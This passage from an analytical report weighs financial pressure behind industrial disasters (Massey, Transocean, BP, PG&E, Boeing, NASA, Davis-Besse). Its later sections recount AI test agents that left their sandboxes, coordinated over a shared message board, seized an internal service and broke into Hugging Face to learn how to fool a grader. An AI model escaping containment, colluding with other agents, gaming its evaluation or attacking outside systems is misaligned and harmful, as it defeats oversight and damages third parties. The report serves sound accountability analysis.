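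Massey's other executives had similar terms. J. Christopher Adkins, the chief operating officer, earned a bonus of $446,809. Of his target bonus, 10% depended on lost-time injuries and 40% on productivity and cost per ton. The bonuses of the president ($395,854) and the chief financial officer ($61,907) had no specific safety measure.

One of Adkins's productivity measures was how far each longwall, a machine that cuts coal along a wide face, advanced in a day. Massey beat the maximum target in 2009. The explosion at Upper Big Branch began at the longwall, where the cutting machine had two worn bits and seven missing water sprays. This looks much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's neglected machine. However, the measure covered all of Massey's longwalls, and the link between the machine's condition and anyone's bonus is only an inference.

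Miners also faced more direct pressure. MSHA reported that when a foreman stopped work to fix the ventilation, the president of the subsidiary that ran the mine threatened to get rid of the whole crew.

In an agreement dated 30 December 2009 and in effect by the time of the explosion, Massey Energy (2009) raised Blankenship's target cash bonus from $900,000 to $1.5 million, with a maximum of two and a half times the new target. The targets for his performance pay included sales volumes, safety, environmental violations and financial results, according to Mining Monthly's *Massey ups ante for Blankenship*.

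### Transocean's "best year" for safety

The drilling contractor Transocean gave safety more weight in executive pay than BP or Massey did and used a better measure, but its formula still produced a good score for 2010. On 20 April that year, its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while drilling a well for BP, killing eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees.

Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011) describes the bonus plan for that year. Safety counted for 25%, cash flow for 50%, new rigs for 10% and a business software project for 15%. The company divided the safety part equally between two measures:

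- The recordable incident rate counts deaths and all injuries that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The result was 0.74, just short of the target of 0.73, and the formula gave a payment of 95.2% of target.
- The potential severity rate gives each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The result was 35.4, better than the target of 38.0, and the formula gave 134.8%.

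Together these came to 115% of target for safety. The formula could produce this score because it averaged results across the whole fleet. Transocean's incidents in 2010 totaled 7,133 severity points over 40.4 million hours of work. Even if the formula had counted each of the nine employees' deaths separately, they would have contributed 270 points, less than 4% of the total.

The recordable rate had also improved, from 0.86 in 2008 to 0.77 in 2009 and 0.74 in 2010, while annual deaths rose from two to four to nine. All nine deaths in 2010 came from one accident, so these numbers do not establish a trend, but they show that the rate is a poor guide to the worst accidents.

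Transocean's board departed from the formula because of the deaths. Its compensation committee accepted a recommendation from the chief executive, Steven Newman, to pay nothing for the recordable rate. The committee still paid for the severity rate, so executives received 67.4% of target for safety and 44.8% of their target bonuses overall. It had been stricter in earlier years, paying nothing for safety in 2008, largely because of deaths that year, and cancelling executives' entire bonuses in 2009 after four deaths in different parts of the world. A much worse accident still happened the following April.

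Barr (2011), in *Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery*, reported that five Transocean executives' bonuses for 2010 totaled $898,282. The company had told shareholders that, by its two safety measures, 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". In correspondence with Transocean (2011), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, asked the company to support this statement more fully.

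After widespread press coverage, the executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. They gave up about $250,000, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Transocean Execs Give Up Fraction of Their Bonuses* (2011). Newman apologised and said the company had never meant to diminish the effect of the tragedy on those who lost loved ones, Offshore Energy reported.

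### Rewards below the top at PG&E and Boeing

At PG&E, the most relevant bonuses went to supervisors for keeping inspection costs down. These bonuses fit the theory better than a chief executive's pay does, because the supervisors could earn more by spending less on the inspections that could have found the worn hook. But PG&E's rules did not require anyone to climb the tower, so a supervisor without such a bonus might not have sent anyone up either.

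Boeing awarded stock to Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, for keeping to the schedule, which raises a similar concern. An engineer who expects such a reward has a reason to protect the schedule at the expense of thorough analysis, because a missed deadline is easier to see than a gap in the analysis. There is no evidence that Teal did this.

### Many companies had similar bonus terms

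Pay terms like BP's and Massey's were common. More than 90% of companies in the energy and utilities sector linked chief executives' bonuses to environmental, health and safety results, according to EHS Daily Advisor, and the usual weight across companies was 5% to 10%. Most companies that paid mainly for financial results had no disaster, so a 10% weight for safety cannot by itself explain the disasters at BP and Massey.

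The bonus may also be a symptom of the directors' concern about costs. Directors who care most about costs are likely to write cost targets into bonuses, and they will probably also set tight budgets and promote frugal managers. At BP, the chief executive's order to cut costs by 25% would have put pressure on refinery managers even if they had earned fixed salaries. Separating the effect of pay from the effect of these other measures requires a case in which pay changed for a reason unrelated to the directors' concern about costs.

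### What studies of pay and safety have found

One such case is SFAS 123R, a mid-2000s accounting rule that required American companies to count share-based pay as an expense, which made stock options less attractive to them. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The holder gains if the share price rises above that price but loses nothing more if it falls further below, so options can encourage executives to take risks.

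*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* examines 1,916 American firms from 2000 to 2018, using records of violations from more than 40 federal agencies and the Justice Department. Tying a chief executive's wealth more closely to swings in the share price was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations and 5.5% higher penalties, and violations fell after an accounting change, HR Grapevine (2025) reported. The study counts violations, not accidents, but it has the advantage of using government records instead of the firms' own injury counts.

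Options for ordinary employees seem to have the opposite effect. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* uses the same accounting change and finds that they reduce injury rates, perhaps because employees stay longer and cooperate more. Whether share-based pay harms safety probably depends on whether the people who hold the options are also the people who might get hurt.

Outside checks may limit the harm that financial incentives do. According to the trade magazine ISHN, Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that just met profit forecasts, but the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, at firms with many government contracts, and in states where injuries did more to raise what employers paid for workers' compensation.

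None of these studies tests whether paying executives for safety prevents accidents. Such a test is difficult because the injury rate, the usual measure of success, also determines the bonus. If reported injuries fall after a company introduces a safety bonus, the work may have become safer or people may have stopped reporting injuries. According to *Viewpoint*, a column published by SHRM, an association of human resources managers, OSHA supports using safety as a measure of management but has said it cannot condone programmes that encourage discrimination against workers who report injuries. The agency prefers modest rewards for joining safety committees, suggesting improvements or completing training.

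A convincing study would need an outcome that the company does not record itself, such as hospital admissions or the results of a regulator's audit. The audit at Upper Big Branch suggests how much company records and independent ones could differ. Even then, like most statistical work on safety, the study would mostly measure everyday injuries.

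## Whether financial pressure caused the failures

The table compares four accidents that followed financial pressure. For each, it lists the decision most clearly linked to money, which may not be the decision that did the most harm.

| | BP, Texas City (2005) | PG&E, San Bruno (2010) | PG&E, Camp Fire (2018) | Boeing, 737 MAX (2018 and 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of pressure** | Parent company's percentage budget cuts | Maintenance budgets and earnings targets | Inspection budgets, with bonuses for supervisors who kept to them | Competition with Airbus and a promise to Southwest Airlines |
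| **Company's finances** | Prosperous | Prosperous | Prosperous until the wildfires | Prosperous |
| **Decision** | Chose a smaller flare line (2002) | Relied on a cheaper way of inspecting pipes (2008) | Stopped climbing towers at regular intervals (date unknown) | Asked to leave MCAS out of the flight manual (2016) |
| **Years before the accident** | 3 | 2 | Unknown, but no recorded climb for 17 years | 2.5 |
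| **Warnings** | Consultants and staff feared a major accident, but nobody singled out the drum | Reviewers warned that the effects of deferred maintenance would build up | An engineer called failure "imminent" in 2007, because of old towers and cable | A test pilot reacted too slowly in 2012, and employees later asked about sensor failures |
| **Regulator's part** | One planned process safety inspection, in 1998 | Let PG&E spend its approved revenue as it chose | Found 12 violations, after the fire | Delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks to Boeing |
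| **Evidence that money mattered** | Strong | Moderate | Moderate to weak | Strong for pilot training, weak for the design of MCAS |

### What the accidents have in common

When these companies made the decisions in the table, they could all have paid for the safety work but preferred to use the money elsewhere or to protect their returns. A company's balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to whether its safety work is under pressure.

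In all four cases, financial pressure affected the safeguards more than the original faults, as saving money made the faults harder to find or survive. The faults were a tower that operators overfilled, a bad weld that had been in a pipe since 1956, a hook that wind wore away, and MCAS, which engineers connected to a single sensor.

The intervals in the table are less reliable than they look because they depend on which decision they are measured from. BP's interval is three years if it starts with the smaller flare line, but 14 years if it starts with Amoco's first proposal to eliminate such stacks. An investigator who looks back far enough will find a budget cut at almost any company.

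### Almost every company cuts costs

The main objection to these cases is that investigators studied them because people died. Suppose 90% of large industrial companies cut a maintenance or training budget in any given decade. Even if such cuts had no effect on safety, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that BP, PG&E and Boeing had all made them. If only 10% of companies did, the chance would be 0.1%, and finding cuts at all three would be striking. Nobody can tell how strongly these cases suggest that cuts cause disasters without knowing how common cuts are among companies that had no disaster.

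More specific evidence carries more weight, because presumably fewer companies have rejected a safeguard over its cost and then had an accident that it would have prevented. But a refinery may reject hundreds of proposals, and one of them looks important only after an explosion.

Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know that something happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. An investigator reading old memos knows which warning came true, but the manager who received them had to choose among many. BP's 2003 ranking of risks at Texas City left out the unit that later exploded, so a manager who trusted it would have had reason to spend the money on the 80 risks it listed.

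A fair control group for Texas City would be refineries of similar age that also had stacks venting to the open air. Some would have cut their budgets heavily and others would not. Reviewers would read each refinery's audits, budgets and rejected proposals without knowing which refineries later had accidents. They would then compare how often disasters occurred at the refineries that made heavy cuts and at those that did not.

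Such a study would be very hard to do. Investigators rarely obtain 30,000 internal documents from a refinery that has not had a major accident. Major accidents are also so rare that chance could explain even a large difference between groups of plants. Suppose that 100 plants with heavy cuts each had a yearly accident risk of 1 in 200, and that 100 plants without them had a risk of 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, the first group would have five accidents on average and the second would have one. But even if the cuts made no difference, at least five of six accidents would fall in the first group about 11% of the time. Cohn and Wardlaw's research on debt did include companies without disasters, but it measured injuries to workers, not failures of products or plants.

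PG&E's power lines allow a rough comparison. PG&E inspected similar lines about as often as the one that started the Camp Fire, but they did not cause a disaster on that scale, so the inspection schedule was not enough to cause the fire by itself.

The selection problem is more serious for general claims than for claims about individual cases. If a document shows that managers rejected a flare partly to save money, and engineers can show that a flare would have saved lives, then cost-cutting contributed to those deaths, even if many other companies cut costs safely. But the document cannot show how likely a similar cut elsewhere is to end in disaster.

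### Columbia: budget cuts without shareholders

The demand for profit cannot be the whole problem, since NASA, a public agency with no shareholders, has also had safety failures. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the loss partly to budget cuts and a fixed deadline.

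Over the previous decade, the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. Much of the pressure came from the International Space Station, which kept exceeding its budget. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover the station's overruns from its human space flight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA also outsourced some safety oversight and delayed upgrades that would have made the shuttle safer.

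The deadline was 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a section of the station called Node 2. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding the station if it missed the date. Managers considered the date realistic when they set it in 2001, but after a series of delays, meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch, like the clock in Boeing's conference room. Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue pressure. Staff disagreed, and the Board found that most of the evidence supported the staff.

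In October 2002, while NASA was trying to catch up with its schedule, another shuttle lost foam from the same part of its fuel tank. Managers had classified every earlier known loss from that area as an "in-flight anomaly", but they put this one in a less serious category. They also let the deadline for finding the cause slip until after Columbia's launch.

This timing suggests that the schedule influenced how managers treated the foam, and the Board had no doubt that the pressure affected Columbia. But the evidence is less direct than a written decision to save money would be. One worker told the Board that schedule pressure "probably" affected decisions subconsciously, which is plausible but impossible to check.

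The shuttle was also dangerous before most of the cuts. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported estimates that the shuttle was between 97% and 99% reliable. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia. Even at 99% reliability, the chance of completing that many without losing a shuttle was only 42% (0.99⁸⁷), so a second loss was more likely than not even if the budget had stayed the same.

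Columbia is evidence against blaming shareholders alone, but it supports the broader claim that tight budgets and deadlines weaken safety work. BP could have paid for a flare out of its profits, whereas NASA did not have enough money for everything it was trying to do. In 1990 a government-appointed committee had already warned that the agency was attempting too much with too little margin. To protect the shuttle's budget, NASA would probably have had to give up or delay another programme.

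### Nuclear plants sold to profit-seeking owners

The sale of American nuclear plants allows a test with a comparison group, which accident investigations lack. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

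Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected all reactors:

effect of the sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

In an invented example, malfunctions fall from 10 a year to 6 at the sold reactors and from 10 to 8 at the others. The estimated effect of the sales is (−4) − (−2), or two fewer malfunctions a year. The method assumes that malfunctions would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. Hausman also accounted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

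Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it may have improved. Hausman found fewer unplanned changes in power, which indicate a malfunction, and fewer fires and serious enforcement actions, though the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Workers also received less radiation. Other researchers had found that the sold plants increased their output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total, so any improvement in safety did not come from running less.

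In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because shutdowns had become more expensive for them. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a large profit whenever it stops. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, its owner loses $480,000 each day it is shut down. Under the old rules, a utility could pass much of this loss on to its customers.

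The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but does not show that the sales made them more dangerous.

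Neither study could measure the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer minor failures also have a lower risk of a major one. Texas City's low injury rate gives some reason to doubt this, although reactor malfunctions are much more closely related to process safety than falls and cuts are. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

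The nuclear evidence therefore shows that stronger financial incentives don't always harm safety. They can help when neglect soon leads to breakdowns that the owner has to pay for. That incentive was missing for BP's blowdown drum, because the refinery could operate for years without a flare and lose nothing.

### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The cost of a shutdown can also give an owner a reason to postpone an inspection. In late 2001, FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, persuaded the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to let it delay one. When the plant shut down in February 2002, the inspection led to the discovery of a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, the steel cap on top of the reactor.

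*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how close the reactor came to an accident. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel in the cap, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The lining was not meant to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

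The plant's managers had been postponing other work for much longer, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Staff could examine the cap only by pushing a camera through small holes near its edge, and an engineer estimated in 1996 that this method let them see 50% to 60% of it. In 1990 the plant first considered cutting larger openings, but it dropped the plan in 1992. Staff proposed it again in 1994, and managers put it off at least 11 times.

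The managers' recorded reasons were that safety did not require the openings and that some similar plants did not have them. They did not mention cost. Production pressure had a clearer effect on cleaning. Some staff said they left boric acid on the cap partly because they were under pressure to finish refuelling on time and partly because they believed it would not corrode the steel. In 2000 the people filming the cap were astonished to find "mountains" of it, but the plant restarted without anyone assessing the damage.

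The better-known delay was much shorter. In August 2001, after cracked tubes had turned up at other plants, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when it planned to refuel the reactor. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency eventually agreed to let it run until 16 February.

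The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) found that FirstEnergy had explained the cost of an extra shutdown to senior officials. NRC staff voted twice on the company's proposal. In the first vote, three wanted to close the plant. In the second, they voted only on whether a serious failure was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The Inspector General concluded that the delay was due in large part to the wish to spare FirstEnergy money.

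Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected this conclusion in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He replied that the agency considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety. The cracks in the tubes were no worse than the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion of the cap. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise their decision based on what the inspection later found.

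Meserve was right that the delay did not create the hole, which had probably been growing for several years. Tests suggested that leaking boric acid could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, it would have removed about half an inch in the 47 days between the two dates.

GAO's criticism is harder to dismiss as hindsight because it concerns what the NRC knew at the time. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC also took a year to document its reasons. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was not balanced.

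Davis-Besse also shows how hard it would be to assemble a fair control group. Until March 2002 it would have counted as a plant that had postponed work without harm. The NRC rated its operator a "good performer" during the years when the acid was probably eating through the cap, and Hausman's measures might not have revealed the problem either. Workers discovered the hole only because a tube they were repairing tipped sideways. Some of the companies that seem to have cut costs safely may also have avoided an accident only by luck and never found out.

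Because of the neglect, FirstEnergy's plant stayed closed for two years and the company paid $28 million in fines, according to the NRC.

### How much financial pressure explains in each case

Financial pressure is a necessary cause if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a contributing factor if it made the harm more likely or more severe, and only a background condition if it was present but nobody has connected it to what failed.

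Financial pressure contributed to the accident at BP's Texas City refinery. It was close to a necessary cause of the high death toll, but managers might have left the drum without a flare even with a larger budget.

**PG&E.** Financial pressure probably contributed to both the San Bruno explosion and the Camp Fire, but this is less certain for the fire. If PG&E stopped climbing its towers for a reason unrelated to money, financial pressure may have been only a background condition for the fire.

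**Boeing.** Commercial pressure was a contributing factor in the crashes because it affected pilot training, but it was only a background condition for the decision to rely on one sensor. Boeing's payments to shareholders were also a background condition.

Budget cuts at NASA and the Node 2 deadline contributed to the loss of Columbia, mainly by making it harder for managers to stop and deal with the foam. The shuttle was already so risky that the accident might have happened without them.

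Pressure to finish refuelling on time contributed to the corrosion at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant by discouraging staff from removing the acid and checking the steel. The company argued openly about money only over the final delay, when most of the damage had probably already happened.

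## OpenAI: the July 2026 attack by its AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. There are no reports of injuries, so the incident was far less serious than the industrial disasters. But OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks, and California has since blamed a culture that favoured growth and speed over safety.

### The attack on Hugging Face

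An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents from affecting anything outside.

The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards that its products have, because a model that refuses to hack would score badly however capable it was. Most of the agents' activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5%, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*.

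OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, the agents got onto the internet and set up a shared message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

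Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the hacking. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of it made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

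The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives roughly four and a half, probably because it includes the agents' earlier steps.

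### Warnings before the attack

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
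- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Staff found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- On 5 and 6 July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the staff who investigated the June alert had already found a message board. As with MCAS at Boeing, some people in the company knew about the danger, but the information did not reach those who needed it. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted a faster response.

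Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California says OpenAI itself reported finding out from Hugging Face, but in its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The technical report suggests that both accounts are partly right. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. The next day the two companies compared stolen login credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

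### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging AI labs from inviting investigators in future.

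METR's agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and METR did not investigate why OpenAI resumed testing so quickly or whether anyone had asked for stronger safeguards. By contrast, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could read BP's budgets and emails when it investigated Texas City. METR's report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't be used to argue for or against financial pressure as a cause.

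### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development above safety. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

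Some of the complaint matches OpenAI's own account, but a court has yet to test the rest.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack | Established: OpenAI and METR agree |
| OpenAI missed signs that agents had escaped | Established: OpenAI's own report lists them |
| OpenAI knew its testing environment was inadequate | Alleged |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state's account of what OpenAI told it |
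| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged |
| A culture of growth and speed led to the attack | Alleged |

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control, Xinhua reported. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint includes incidents in which agents took data from Australian government websites. The state also says some agents reached records containing employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Without details of all the incidents, it is hard to tell how many were serious.

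The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements.

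OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published detailed reports and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. Attorney General Bonta disputes this, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

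Incidents at other labs support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. For example, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from a separate suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. These incidents do not explain why OpenAI kept testing after its own warnings. They also do not rule out commercial pressure, because the labs compete with one another and may all be skipping the same precautions.

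### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test on 20 July and shut down the research model within days. It said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning. It also said it would slow down developing new capabilities when safeguards needed to catch up. METR reported in October that outside testers had since found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

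### Evidence of speed, but not of financial pressure

No known document links OpenAI's weak safeguards to investors, a revenue target or a deadline. At Texas City, by contrast, a BP manager wrote that he was choosing a smaller flare line to save money. The nearest equivalents at OpenAI are the advice on 27 June to let the test continue and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI has not published the reasons for either.

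There is better evidence that OpenAI valued speed. It restarted the tests within two days of finding that agents had taken over an internal service. After the attack, it said that stricter controls would come "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that the earlier controls had let research go faster. In its technical report, OpenAI said the earlier controls "balanced security and utility", because some tasks needed access to web pages or software packages. These statements show a trade-off between security and convenient research, but OpenAI's researchers may have wanted to work quickly even without pressure from investors.

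OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so a launch date for it cannot explain the weak safeguards. Pressure to launch other products could still have affected the research. On 19 July, a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the internal service that agents had taken over before. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but this does not show that Astra's schedule influenced anyone's decision about safeguards.

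Florida has more explicitly accused OpenAI of putting speed to market and commercial gain above users' safety, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The case is about harm to ChatGPT users, so even if Florida proves its claim, that would be only indirect evidence about the July attack.

OpenAI may have documents that could settle whether financial pressure played a part. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general demanded all records of concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. If a manager rejected such a recommendation because of its cost or a deadline, that decision would be comparable to BP's decision about the flare line. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, a member of the coalition, has blamed a badly managed test and did not mention money.

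Better protection was available before the attack. Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that a review tool it already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The test required a model that would hack, but a monitor that only alerted staff would probably not have spoiled the results. Monitoring uses computing power that researchers might want for other work, so cost is a plausible reason for going without it. Without evidence that it was the reason, financial pressure is only a possible background condition for the attack.

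### Other explanations

OpenAI may have underestimated its agents. It says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* indicates. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

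This explanation is convincing for May but less so for July, because staff had by then seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. Vaughan's account of NASA may fit July better. The earlier escapes had done little visible harm, and OpenAI treated the July outage as an ordinary security fault, repairing the software and restarting the tests. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But OpenAI may have taken that danger seriously in general and still failed to recognise an early case of it.

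Competition for scientific results is another possible motive. Researchers may want to be the first to build a more capable model whether or not it makes money, and NASA's experience shows that an organisation without shareholders can also put its schedule ahead of safety. At an AI lab this motive is hard to separate from a financial one, because better models attract customers and investors. OpenAI's published account of the July tests contains no direct evidence of it.

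Poor communication is the explanation with the most direct evidence. One team saw the message board in May and another identified it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about it. Haste may have made this worse, but teams under no pressure also fail to pass on information.

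## Deferred maintenance compared with deferred AI safety work

OpenAI had weeks of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did much of the necessary security work only afterwards. AI labs can also put off pre-release testing, safety research, documentation and promised safeguards. The closest industrial parallel is deferred maintenance, such as the thinning pipe that BP left unrepaired at Texas City. The parallel fits security work fairly well but fits safety research badly, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI model reliably safe.

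### Testing before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing its 2023 model GPT-4, but only days for the newer and more capable o3. Testers had discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months, according to a summary by TechBriefly (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test another model, GPT-4o, before its launch.

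People involved in testing o3 said that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with competitors. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that save time. Because of this automation, the amount of testing probably fell less than the number of days spent on it. But OpenAI had promised specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models.

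Labs also let outside organisations test some models. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the published testing times and spot-checked the results. The list includes these examples:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
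| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days, about four weeks, that the European Union's code of practice for AI describes as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with earlier models, so the figures do not show a steady decline, and labs often publish no figure. The clearest case of unfinished work is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo gave no assessment because developing the experiments it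 needed would have taken too long.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer outside tests take up a lab's staff time and can delay a release. They think labs could manage most of these problems by borrowing practices from other industries, such as appointing one person to coordinate each assessment.

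### The promise of 20% for safety research

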